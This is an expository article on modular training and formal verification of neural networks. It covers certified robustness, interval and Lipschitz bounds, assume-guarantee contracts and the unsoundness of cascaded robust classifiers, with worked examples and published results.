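# Modular training of neural networks for verifiable robustness and failure localisation

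## What is trained and verified separately, and what is claimed for it

In modular training, engineers train the parts of a neural network system separately, or train them together while limiting how they interact. A part is a module if it has its own inputs and outputs and engineers can train, test or replace it separately. The values that one module passes to the next are the interface between them. The idea comes from ordinary engineering, where modularity lets people understand a system by analysing its parts one at a time, as *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) notes. For neural networks, the more ambitious hope is that small parts will be easier to prove things about and that, when the whole system fails, someone will be able to tell which part was at fault.

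### Chains of functions and adversarial examples

A neural network is a chain of simple functions. Take a small classifier that receives a colour photograph of a traffic sign, 32 pixels by 32, and returns one score each for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit". The input $x$ is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the network computes

$$f(x) = f_3(f_2(f_1(x))).$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ each multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add constants, and apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. $f_3$ does the same without the ReLU, and the largest of its three outputs decides the label.

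The weights and constants are the network's parameters. In end-to-end training, the developer feeds in labelled photographs, measures the error of the final scores, and adjusts all the parameters in all three functions to reduce it. This procedure sets no separate target for $f_1$, which can output any numbers that $f_2$ and $f_3$ can turn into the right label. That freedom helps accuracy but makes it hard to tell later whether $f_1$ worked correctly.

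An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign could make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) attribute the problem partly to the number of possible inputs. LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, takes images of 6,272 bits, so there are $2^{6272}$ possible images, and training covers almost none of them. Failures on the other inputs rarely turn up by chance, but an attacker can search for them efficiently.

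### Surviving attacks and carrying a certificate

Any claim of robustness needs a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input or interface that the claim covers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The quick way to test such a claim is to attack the network. Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a bundle of four attack methods, and *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget. Standardising the attacks improved these measurements. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than fifty defended models, they found that earlier evaluations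 had overstated robustness, often by more than ten percentage points. But even a stronger attack cannot prove that a model is robust. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that inferring robustness from a failed attack treats one failed search as a statement about every input.

A certificate is a statement about every input. For a photograph $x_0$ with correct label $c$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, it is a computed proof that

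$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon, \quad f \text{ gives } x \text{ the label } c.$$

A verifier is the program that looks for the proof. It is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if, given enough time, it always either finds the proof or produces a counterexample. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a sound verifier certifies as robust. For a fixed budget and test set, the true share of robust, correctly classified inputs lies between certified accuracy and attacked accuracy. The gap can be wide, and much of the interest in modular training comes from the wish to raise certified accuracy.

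A certificate also covers only changes within its budget. Snow over half the stop sign changes colour values by far more than 8 steps, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover it.

### Why proofs become expensive

The fast verifiers work by bound propagation. They start from the range that each input may take and compute, function by function, a range that is guaranteed to contain each output. The simplest version treats the values in the middle as if they were independent, and that makes the ranges too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a tiny example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, and set

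$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z = y_1 + y_2.$$

Since $z = 2x_1$, its true range is $[-2, 2]$. But interval arithmetic bounds $y_1$ and $y_2$ separately, each by $[-2, 2]$, and then bounds $z$ by $[-4, 4]$ without accounting for the relation between them. This bound is sound but twice as wide as it should be, and the excess compounds as more functions are chained. Eventually the ranges are too loose to prove anything, and the verifier returns "unknown".

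A complete verifier then has to split the problem into cases. Wherever a ReLU's input range includes both positive and negative values, the verifier treats the two signs separately and recomputes the bounds for each. If 40 ReLUs in the sign classifier remain undecided, the worst case is $2^{40}$ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Better methods prune most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no method will run in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. *Certified Learning* states as a proposition that some families of networks force exponential time on any complete verifier. Taken literally, that would prove P ≠ NP, so it is safer to read the proposition as a remark about known methods. Memory is a separate constraint. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's runs, a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units needed about 4 GB for that layer's weights alone,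 and nearly 27 GB at the peak of the verification.

The best current evidence of how much this limits certification in practice comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winning verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%, so certification is often feasible. However, the problems have to fit a time limit, and some of the networks are smaller versions of what people use. The two vision transformers, an architecture common in current image systems, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

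For one set of networks in the competition, the proposer trained ordinary and widened versions of the same image classifier to be easy to certify, and gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Data and budget | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
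| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At the small budget, the wider network is more accurate than the ordinary one but has fewer certificates. It could still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier timed out on some images. If all of those images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the ordinary one 72.6%. At the larger budget, widening made almost no difference to the timeouts, so they depend on how the developer trained the network as well as on its size.

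Splitting a network into modules can reduce the number of cases a verifier must check. If the 40 undecided ReLUs fall into two modules of 20, and a verifier can handle each module alone, the worst case drops from 1.1 trillion combinations to $2 \times 2^{20}$, about 2.1 million. Some empirical evidence also suggests that parts are easier to verify. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general-purpose software verifiers, which check a network as program code, did best on individual layers and activation functions and solved only a single-digit percentage of the problems on whole networks.

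However, verifying the second module alone requires an assumption about the inputs it will receive from the first, and a loose assumption (the $[-4, 4]$ above) can leave more ReLUs undecided than before. Sometimes the split itself makes verification harder. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes a "learned index", which predicts where a record sits in a database. The original design was a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction selected the next network to run. Verifiers handled this selection step poorly, so the team that proposed the problem replaced the tree with one larger network.

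### Four things called modular

Papers use "modular" for at least four different arrangements, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another. The sign classifier can illustrate all of them.

In block-by-block training, the developer attaches a temporary scoring layer to $f_1$, trains the two together to recognise signs, then discards the temporary layer and freezes $f_1$. The developer then trains $f_2$ in the same way, using $f_1$'s outputs as its inputs, and repeats the process for each later block. The finished network has the same architecture as one trained end to end, so verifying it as a whole is no easier unless the training also kept the values at each interface within useful limits.

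Another arrangement is to train several complete classifiers on separate data, run them in parallel and combine their answers. Three copies of the sign classifier might each learn from a different third of the photographs and settle the label by majority vote. A tampered training photograph reaches only one copy, whereas a photograph tampered with at the time of use reaches all three, so the arrangement should help much more against tampering with the training data than against adversarial examples.

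A developer can also keep a single network and train it so that its parts interact little. Räuker and colleagues call this "soft" modularity, in contrast to the "hard" kind that the architecture imposes. For the sign classifier, the developer could penalise connections between two halves of $f_2$, or use gradient routing, a method that controls which parameters change in response to which data. The developer might let speed-limit photographs alter only twenty chosen units, hoping that deleting those units later removes the ability to read speed limits and nothing else. *selective modularity a research agenda* sets out a programme built on gradient routing that aims to provide checkable assurances about what a model can and cannot do. It acknowledges that the structure might reduce performance too much or not help with safety.

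Finally, a pipeline gives separate jobs to separate networks. One network could report the sign's shape and colour, and a second could turn "red octagon" into "stop". Pipelines are already common. Fact-checking systems, as *SoK* (2026) describes them, may use one model to detect manipulated images, another to judge whether a passage supports a claim and a third to write the justification, and an adversary can probe each of them. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) applies the proposal to a pipeline. Before deployment, a verifier checks one module of a robot's control system and divides that module's possible inputs into a region where it can certify the module as safe and a remainder where it cannot. In the certified region, the robot acts on the module's output directly. Elsewhere, a separate safeguard checks the action and substitutes a safe one if necessary. This guarantee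 has actually been computed, but it is modest, since it covers only one module on part of its input space.

### Three claims

Advocates of modular training tend to run three promises together.

1. Composition: guarantees for the modules yield a guarantee for the whole system.
2. Localisation: when the system gives a wrong output, someone can identify the module whose fault caused it.
3. Containment: an attack on one module, or a fault in it, stays confined to that module.

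The localisation claim is often the one advertised. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a research group's summary of its work on splitting trained networks into modules, states that engineers can trace faulty behaviour to a module and replace that module. A design that allows this need not also provide composition and containment, for reasons the sign classifier illustrates.

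Suppose both networks in the pipeline are certified, and every output the shape network can produce within its budget falls inside the set of inputs for which the label network is certified. The two certificates are then matching contracts, which are guarantees of the form "if the inputs satisfy this, the outputs will satisfy that". Together they ensure that no change to the photograph within the budget can alter the label. If a sign is so muddy that it falls well outside the budget, the system can still get it wrong, and nothing stops the error from reaching the final label. If the interface also carries a hundred unnamed numbers instead of a shape and a colour, nobody can tell which network failed, because nobody knows what the right numbers would have been.

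Failures can be localised without certificates or any other guarantee if the interface between modules carries readable words. For example, if a photograph shows a stop sign but the shape network outputs "circle" and the system outputs "speed limit", an engineer can see that the shape network made the error, even though the error spread through the entire system.

The three voting classifiers provide only containment. If one fails and the other two are right, the label is still correct. None of the three has a certificate, so there are none to compose. When the vote is wrong, at least two classifiers must have failed, so the error can't be traced to a single one.

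### The 2020 proposal

Berghoff and colleagues, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, put forward an early version of the idea in a 2020 paper on "connectionist" AI, a term that covers neural networks and similar learned models. They thought practically usable verification results were scarce. They suggested that if explanation and verification methods can be made to work on moderately small models, it might be possible to map a system's core functions to small models and check those. They also recommended asking at the planning stage whether a task divides into sub-tasks, in the hope that the resulting modules would be simpler to interpret and monitor than an end-to-end system. They saw a benefit for data protection too, because a developer could use certain data to train only certain modules and later "unlearn" it by replacing them.

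The paper argues that this approach is worth trying but reports no experiment that tests it. More importantly, it gives no rule for verifying the whole system from its verified modules, and the composition claim depends entirely on such a rule.

The paper is more guarded about containment. It suggests running several AI systems in parallel and taking a majority vote, but warns that an adversarial example built to fool one model often transfers to others. To counter this, it proposes using different kinds of model with training sets that overlap little, and it presents the benefit as an intuition.

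The paper also raises the risk of poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. In its example, a poisoned network reads ordinary stop signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit of 100. Normal testing would be very unlikely to reveal this. The paper warns that an attacker may have "a much better opportunity" for poisoning when a system keeps learning from fresh data. This warning is about continual learning, not modules as such, but it does apply to a modular system whose owner keeps retraining individual modules in service. The paper's concern about models and data bought from outside applies more directly, since a market in reusable modules would lead developers to buy many of them.

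They also note, in discussing continual learning, that a robustness or correctness result holds only for the version of the model that was analysed. The same applies to any replaceable module. If the shape network is retrained, its certificate no longer holds. The label network's certificate remains valid, but it is useful only if the new shape network keeps its outputs within the range guaranteed for the old one.

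## Proofs that guarantees for modules add up

Software engineering already had a rule of the kind that the 2020 proposal lacked, called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applied it to systems that contain neural networks. The rule is sound, but how much it proves about a neural network depends on the statement that links one module to the next, and a good statement is hard to find.

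### The assume-guarantee rule

In its simplest form the rule combines two checks.

1. Module 1 guarantees A.
2. Module 2 guarantees P whenever A holds.

The first check shows that A holds on every run, and the second shows that P holds whenever A does. The combined system therefore guarantees P, and nobody has to analyse both modules at once.

Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the rule with an automatic braking system. A neural network identifies the colour of a traffic light from camera images, and a second module, made up of the brakes and the vehicle, responds to the network's output. P is the requirement that the car stops within three seconds when the light is red. A is the statement "if the light is red, the network outputs 'red'". An engineer who proves A for the network, and separately proves that the car stops within three seconds of a "red" output, has proved P.

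Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) make this exact for control systems in series in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*. Their contract is a pair $(D, \Omega)$, where $D$ is the set of inputs the module may assume it receives and $\Omega$ is the set of input-output pairs it must stay inside. The combined contract covers an input only if the input lies in $D_1$ and every output that $\Omega_1$ permits for it lies in $D_2$. They prove that two systems in series satisfy the combined contract if each satisfies its own. The condition applies to every output the first contract permits, which may be many more than the first system ever produces.

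An engineer can replace a module without repeating the other checks if the new module's contract refines the old one. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines one contract as refining another if it makes no additional assumptions and guarantees at least as much.

Feedback makes the rule harder to apply. If two modules each rely on the other's guarantee, the argument can be circular, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that sound rules for this case need an induction, for example over time. This problem does not arise in a plain chain of modules, because values pass in only one direction.

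### Budgets along a chain

For adversarial examples, A is a limit on how far the values at an interface can move. Let the modules be $g_1, \dots, g_n$. For an unaltered photograph $x$, write $z_0 = x$ and $z_i = g_i(z_{i-1})$, so that $z_i$ is what module $i$ passes on. The contract for module $i$ is

$$\text{if } \|u - z_{i-1}\| \le \varepsilon_{i-1}, \text{ then } \|g_i(u) - z_i\| \le \varepsilon_i.$$

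The bars measure the size of a change, such as the largest change in any coordinate. For a given budget on the change in its input, each module has a bound on the change in its output, and that bound is the next module's budget.

If every module satisfies its contract, no change to the photograph within $\varepsilon_0$ can move the final output by more than $\varepsilon_n$. The proof is by induction. Let $x'$ be any altered photograph within the budget, and let $z'_0 = x'$ and $z'_i = g_i(z'_{i-1})$. Then $\|z'_0 - z_0\| \le \varepsilon_0$ by choice of $x'$. If $\|z'_{i-1} - z_{i-1}\| \le \varepsilon_{i-1}$, then $z'_{i-1}$ meets module $i$'s assumption, so the contract gives $\|z'_i - z_i\| \le \varepsilon_i$. The bound therefore holds at every interface, including the last.

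If no score of a classifier can move by more than $\varepsilon_n$, the highest score can fall by at most $\varepsilon_n$ and any other score can rise by at most $\varepsilon_n$. The label is therefore certified if the highest score leads every other score by more than $2\varepsilon_n$. For example, if the "stop sign" score leads by 1.0, the label is certified when $\varepsilon_n = 0.4$, which requires a lead of more than 0.8. When $\varepsilon_n = 0.6$, the result is "unknown" because certification requires a lead of more than 1.2.

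The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it applies equally to a network trained end-to-end and split into modules afterwards. Modular training can only help by making the numbers $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ smaller or easier to compute.

### Interval bounds through one layer

The cheapest way to get these numbers is interval arithmetic. Take a module with inputs $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.5$, each free to move by 0.1, and outputs

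$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 3b + 0.3).$$

With no change to the inputs, the two sums are 1.5 and −0.2, so the module outputs 1.5 and 0. A weighted sum can move by at most the budget times the total size of its weights. That is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$ for the first sum and $0.1 \times (1 + 3) = 0.4$ for the second, so the sums lie in $[1.2, 1.8]$ and $[-0.6, 0.2]$. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the endpoints:

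$$y_1 \in [1.2, 1.8], \qquad y_2 \in [0, 0.2].$$

This box is the module's guarantee and the next module's assumption. Each range is exact on its own, but the box includes combinations of outputs that the module cannot produce. For example, $y_2$ reaches 0.2 only when $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0.4$, and then $y_1$ is 1.8, so the corner $(1.2, 0.2)$ never occurs. If the next module computes $y_1 - y_2$, the box gives $[1.0, 1.8]$, while the true range is about $[1.2, 1.73]$. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that solving an optimisation problem for each unit can account for such dependencies.

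Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, study how fast this excess compounds with depth. Numerical analysts call this compounding the wrapping effect. A simple example is a module that rotates a square by 45 degrees, followed by a module that rotates it back. Interval arithmetic encloses the tilted square in an upright box $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the original square. The second module rotates this box, and the upright box around the result is twice as wide as the original square, although the two modules together change nothing.

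The effect is larger in high dimensions. Krukowski and colleagues show that for random rotations of $n$ coordinates, every layer multiplies the width of the box by about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, while the true bound grows by that factor only once, however many layers there are. With 100 coordinates the factor is about 8, so after five layers the box is about 32,000 times as wide as the input box, although a box 8 times as wide would be enough.

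The precision a particular network loses in this way is hard to measure. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) notes that computing the smallest possible box is intractable for ReLU networks, so it estimates the loss from very small input boxes. Training can reduce the loss, but perhaps never to zero. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that ReLU networks that send different inputs to the same output incur some interval imprecision. Any network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to three scores sends different inputs to the same output.

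### One number per module

The box above belongs to one photograph, so a new photograph needs a new calculation. A Lipschitz constant avoids this. It is the most that a module can stretch any change, or formally the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(u) - g(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all } u, v.$$

An engineer can compute a bound on a module's Lipschitz constant once and attach it to the module. In the chain, each budget is the previous one times the module's constant, so $\varepsilon_n = L_1 L_2 \cdots L_n\,\varepsilon_0$. For Euclidean distance, a weight layer's constant is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases a distance, so multiplying the layers' largest singular values gives a sound bound on the whole network's constant.

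This is close to what advocates of modular verification want, which is one reusable number per part and a rule for combining them. But the product is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. To see how far off the product is, they trained small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, for which a grid search over the inputs approximates the true constant very well. They also tried SeqLip, their own method, which analyses neighbouring layers in pairs.

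| Layers | Product of constants | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers the product is over 1,100 times the grid-search value, so the input budget it can certify is smaller by the same factor. For AlexNet, an early image classifier of realistic size, the product is 36 million. A grid search is infeasible on a network that large, and Scaman and Virmaux leave open how far this figure exceeds the true Lipschitz constant.

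### How 1.5 becomes 9

Two modules without ReLUs are enough to show where precision is lost. Module 1 multiplies its first coordinate by 3 and its second by 0.5. Module 2 multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3.

$$(a, b) \;\to\; (3a,\, 0.5b) \;\to\; (1.5a,\, 1.5b)$$

Each module has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 3, so the product rule gives a bound of $3 \times 3 = 9$, but the system stretches every change by a factor of only 1.5.

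Module 1 stretches changes in the first coordinate, and module 2 then shrinks those same changes. The constant 3 gives the most that module 1 can stretch a change, but doesn't specify the direction. A bound computed from the two constants alone must also hold when the largest change arrives in the direction where module 2 is most sensitive. For example, if both modules multiplied the first coordinate by 3, each would still have the constant 3, and the total would be 9. The bound is therefore loose because the contracts leave out direction, and no rule could guarantee less than 9 from the same two numbers.

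Scaman and Virmaux explain that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if each ReLU layer maps the direction that one matrix stretches most onto the direction to which the next matrix is most sensitive. In wide layers with random directions, the match is only about $1/\pi$, so the product for five layers is about 100 times too large. This estimate describes an ideal case, since it also assumes that each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the directions in successive layers of real networks are not independent.

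Boxes would give exact bounds in this example. An input budget of 0.1 on each coordinate becomes 0.3 and 0.05 after module 1, then 0.15 and 0.15 after module 2. But boxes failed on the two rotations, where the Lipschitz constants are exact because each rotation has constant 1. A box records how much each coordinate can change but not how the coordinates change together, while a Lipschitz constant doesn't distinguish between coordinates at all. Any summary simpler than the module itself discards some information, which loosens the combined guarantee if the next module is sensitive to what was lost.

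### BBPoly and the price of a summary

A richer summary can keep some relations between coordinates. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) builds such a summary into a verifier, BBPoly, and measures the trade-offs.

BBPoly builds on an older verifier, DeepPoly, which bounds each unit above and below by linear expressions in the units of the previous layer. To find a unit's numerical range, DeepPoly substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. Terms can cancel during the substitution, so the bounds account for relations between units that intervals miss. However, DeepPoly repeats the substitution back to the input for every layer, so the computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

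BBPoly divides the network into blocks, usually of three layers. For each output of a block, it keeps one lower and one upper linear bound in terms of the block's inputs and discards the expressions for the layers inside. Back-substitution from later layers can then cross the whole block in one step.

A small example from Zhong and colleagues shows how summarising a block by separate bounds on its outputs loses precision. The block contains two units, $p$ and $q$, and outputs $u = p + q$ and $v = p - q$. A later unit has the upper bound $u + 0.5v + 2$. If the verifier goes back layer by layer, it rewrites this bound as $1.5p + 0.5q + 2$, so half of $q$ cancels before the verifier replaces $p$ and $q$ by their bounds. With the summary, that half can't cancel, because the bound on $u$ already allows for a large $q$ and the bound on $v$ for a small one. The later unit's range is then $[1, 6]$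 instead of $[1, 5.5]$.

They ran both verifiers on nine networks of 1,610 to 967,000 units, using the first 100 test images of either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of images certified and the average time per image for some of the smaller networks. Budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | Budget | DeepPoly | BBPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 fully connected layers | 0.005 | 92 (3.3 s) | 74 (2.8 s) |
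| MNIST, 9 fully connected layers | 0.01 | 67 (3.6 s) | 18 (3.2 s) |
| MNIST, 6 fully connected layers | 0.025 | 71 (8.8 s) | 58 (6.7 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.14 | 81 (139 s) | 77 (78 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.16 | 28 (149 s) | 10 (85 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.006 | 31 (91 s) | 31 (42 s) |

On the convolutional networks, BBPoly saves about half the running time, often while losing few certificates. The trade-off is much worse on the nine-layer network, where at a budget of 0.01 it loses almost three quarters of the certificates and saves only 12% of the time. The losses tend to be worst where DeepPoly itself is close to failing, presumably because a slightly looser bound is then enough to change an image's result to "unknown".

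Zhong and colleagues also varied the block size on the nine-layer network. At the 0.01 budget, blocks of three layers gave 18 certificates, blocks of four gave 29 and blocks of five gave 37, with no increase in running time. Larger blocks left fewer interfaces where information could be lost, which counts against verifying a network in many small pieces.

The case for BBPoly is stronger on very large networks. On ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers and 558,000 units, DeepPoly took about 41 hours to analyse one image at a budget of 8/255. A variant of BBPoly that writes each summary directly in terms of the network's inputs took 16 minutes per image on average. It certified 29 of the 46 images that the network classified correctly, and on a test image it used 11.4 GB of memory, compared with DeepPoly's 20.6 GB. DeepPoly finished none of the images within the three-hour limit, so these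 runs can't be used to measure how much precision BBPoly loses. These large networks were also trained with a method meant to make them provably robust, so the result may not hold for ordinary networks.

BBPoly is modular only in its analysis. It works through a finished network's blocks in order, and each block's summary depends on the ranges that the earlier blocks produced for that particular image, so an engineer could not compute the summary in advance and ship it with the block. There are also ways to save time without summaries. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still treats DeepPoly as a widely used method, and speeds it up by generating code specialised to one network and reusing it for every sub-problem.

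### Compositional bounds since 2025

The most promising recent work passes more than one number from layer to layer. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) calls the plain product of constants "highly conservative" and instead passes a "messenger matrix" that carries information about all the earlier layers. The matrix can record that changes have grown threefold in one direction and shrunk by half in another, which is the information needed in the example with 9 and 1.5. Solving for all the layers together takes a great deal of computation in deep networks. The method solves one small problem per layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth, and the result is still a proved upper bound. For small enough input regions, this bound comes close to the exact stretch at the centre of the region.

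The method gives up some independence between the modules in return. As in its predecessor, *ECLipsE* (2024), the more accurate versions use the next layer's weights to choose each layer's matrix. The newer method also uses the range of values that the earlier layers can produce. If a developer replaced a module in the middle, they would have to redo the calculation for everything after it, and the layer just before the new module would no longer have the best matrix for it.

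*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the simplest form of the assume-guarantee rule. Its solvers work on binary variables, or "spins", and the hardware can hold only a limited number of them. To fit a deeper network, the method splits it in two, computes a box that contains every possible output of the first part, and verifies only the second part on that box. A successful check proves that the whole network is robust, but a failed one is inconclusive, because the point in the box that violates robustness may be one that the first part never produces.

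Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves a version of the chain argument for replacing modules in a language model. Suppose each block has a substitute that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on any input, and both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_i$. If the two models already differ by $d_i$ when they reach block $i$, then

$$d_{i+1} \le L_i\, d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

because the block can stretch the existing difference by at most $L_i$ and the substitution adds at most $\varepsilon_i$. Applying this block after block, from $0$ to $n-1$, gives

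$$d_n \le \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n-1} L_j.$$

Andric also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the theorem itself is not in doubt. The problem is the size of the constants. For five of the 22 blocks in TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, Andric lists bounds on $L_i$ that range from about 160,000 to 600,000. When Andric altered the sixteenth block, the difference grew about tenfold by the end of the model on the inputs tried. If each of the six blocks after it had a constant of 100,000, the theorem would allow the difference to grow by a factor of $10^{30}$.

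*BlockCert*'s certificates are also weaker than certificates in the sense used here. The theorem needs $\varepsilon_i$ to hold for every input, but the software records only the largest error on a few prompts, with 251 tokens in the larger set. Andric acknowledges this. The experiments also used substitutes that were copies of the original blocks with the same weights, so the small errors are little evidence of how well a separately trained module would fit.

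### Contracts for learned features

Even with tight bounds, someone would have to decide what each contract should guarantee. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this the main challenge of assume-guarantee reasoning and say it is typically a difficult manual process. In the chain of budgets, a contract such as "these hundred numbers change by at most 0.3" can be written without knowing what the numbers represent, but it guarantees only stability. If the first module misreads an unaltered stop sign, the system can give the wrong label even though the contract holds.

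Learned features alone aren't enough to state a guarantee of correctness. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects and how they relate in space and time, while a network's internal features have no such agreed meaning. They want interfaces that specify the meaning, units and uncertainty of each value and can report "unknown". Even then, they warn, a module can misdescribe a scene in a validly formatted message, and nothing the next module proves from that message can be relied on.

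The choice of units affects even the purely numerical bounds. Nothing in end-to-end training favours one scale for a feature over another. In the example with 9 and 1.5, suppose module 1 multiplies its second output by 6 and module 2 divides it by 6 again. The system still computes the same function, but module 1 now multiplies both coordinates by 3 and module 2 multiplies both by 0.5, so the product of the constants falls from 9 to the exact value, 1.5. The bound therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale at the interface. This is a reason to fix the scale, and limits on the values, during training rather than hope to find good ones afterwards.

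The assumption can also be too wide or too narrow. If a single contract for the first module of the sign classifier covers every photograph, the permitted features must include those of both stop signs and speed limit signs. The second module rightly gives these different labels, so it cannot guarantee any one label over the whole set. If the set is a box, it also contains combinations of features that no photograph produces, where training did nothing to control the second module. An engineer could shrink the set to the features seen in training, but a new photograph may then fall outside it, and the contract would guarantee nothing for that photograph.

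Păsăreanu and colleagues face this problem in the braking example. "The light is red" is not a statement about pixels, and they note that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for learned components. They therefore group training images that lie close together and share a label, then use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives that label throughout the region around each group. The resulting contract for the camera network covers only the regions where the proof succeeds, so the combined proof shows only that the car stops for red lights whose images fall inside one of those regions. For any other image, a monitor has to detect that the assumption has failed and switch the car to a safe action.

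## Proofs and attacks for classifiers trained separately and combined

Certificates for modules in a chain can be combined because each module's guarantee is the next module's assumption. Many other modular systems run several complete classifiers on the same photograph and merge their labels with a simple rule. Certifying every classifier in such an ensemble certifies the ensemble only under some rules, and researchers found in 2022 that a rule introduced in 2018 is unsound.

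### Cascades

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, proposed the rule to get around a side effect of certified training. Their method trains a network to minimise an upper bound on its error under attack. This constrains the network so heavily that many of its weights end up at exactly zero, leaving part of its capacity unused. So they trained a sequence of networks, called a cascade. The first network trains on every image. They then remove the training images that it can certify, train the second network on the rest, and so on. To classify a new image, the cascade runs the networks in the same order and uses the label from the first one that can certify the image. They treated that network's certificate as a certificate for the whole cascade.

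Cascades appeared to substantially reduce certified error, the share of test images that a system misclassifies or cannot certify. For a small network on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, certified error fell from 4.99% for a single network to 3.13% for the cascade. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, the best cascade reduced it from 46.11% to 36.41%. With the small MNIST network, however, the cascade also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 1.37% to 3.13%. This matches its certified error, so every image it classified correctly was also reported as certified.

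### Two sound classifiers and an unsound cascade

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's certificates can be false even when all its members' certificates are true. Their proof is a counterexample with two classifiers.

Suppose an input is a single number and the budget is 1. Classifier A answers "speed limit" for inputs above −0.5, classifier B does so for inputs of 1.5 or more, and both answer "stop" otherwise. Each classifier certifies an input exactly when its answer is the same everywhere within a distance of 1, so both are sound. The cascade tries A first.

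| Input | Classifier A | Classifier B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "speed limit", no certificate | "stop", certified | "stop", certified |
| 0.8 | "speed limit", certified | "stop", no certificate | "speed limit", certified |

At 0, A has no certificate because its output changes at −0.5, which is within the budget. B's output changes at 1.5, outside the budget, so B certifies "stop" and the cascade returns that label. At 0.8, A's change at −0.5 is 1.3 away, outside the budget, so A certifies "speed limit" and the cascade returns that label instead. The cascade's certificate at 0 is false because the two inputs are only 0.8 apart, within the budget, and get different labels.

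Both certificates hold. B is certified at 0 to output "stop" everywhere within a distance of 1, and it does so at 0.8. A is certified at 0.8 to output "speed limit" everywhere within a distance of 1, and it does so at 0. But the cascade's label also depends on which classifier's output it uses, and neither certificate covers that. The cascade switches from B to A at 0.5, so its label changes there even though neither classifier's own output does.

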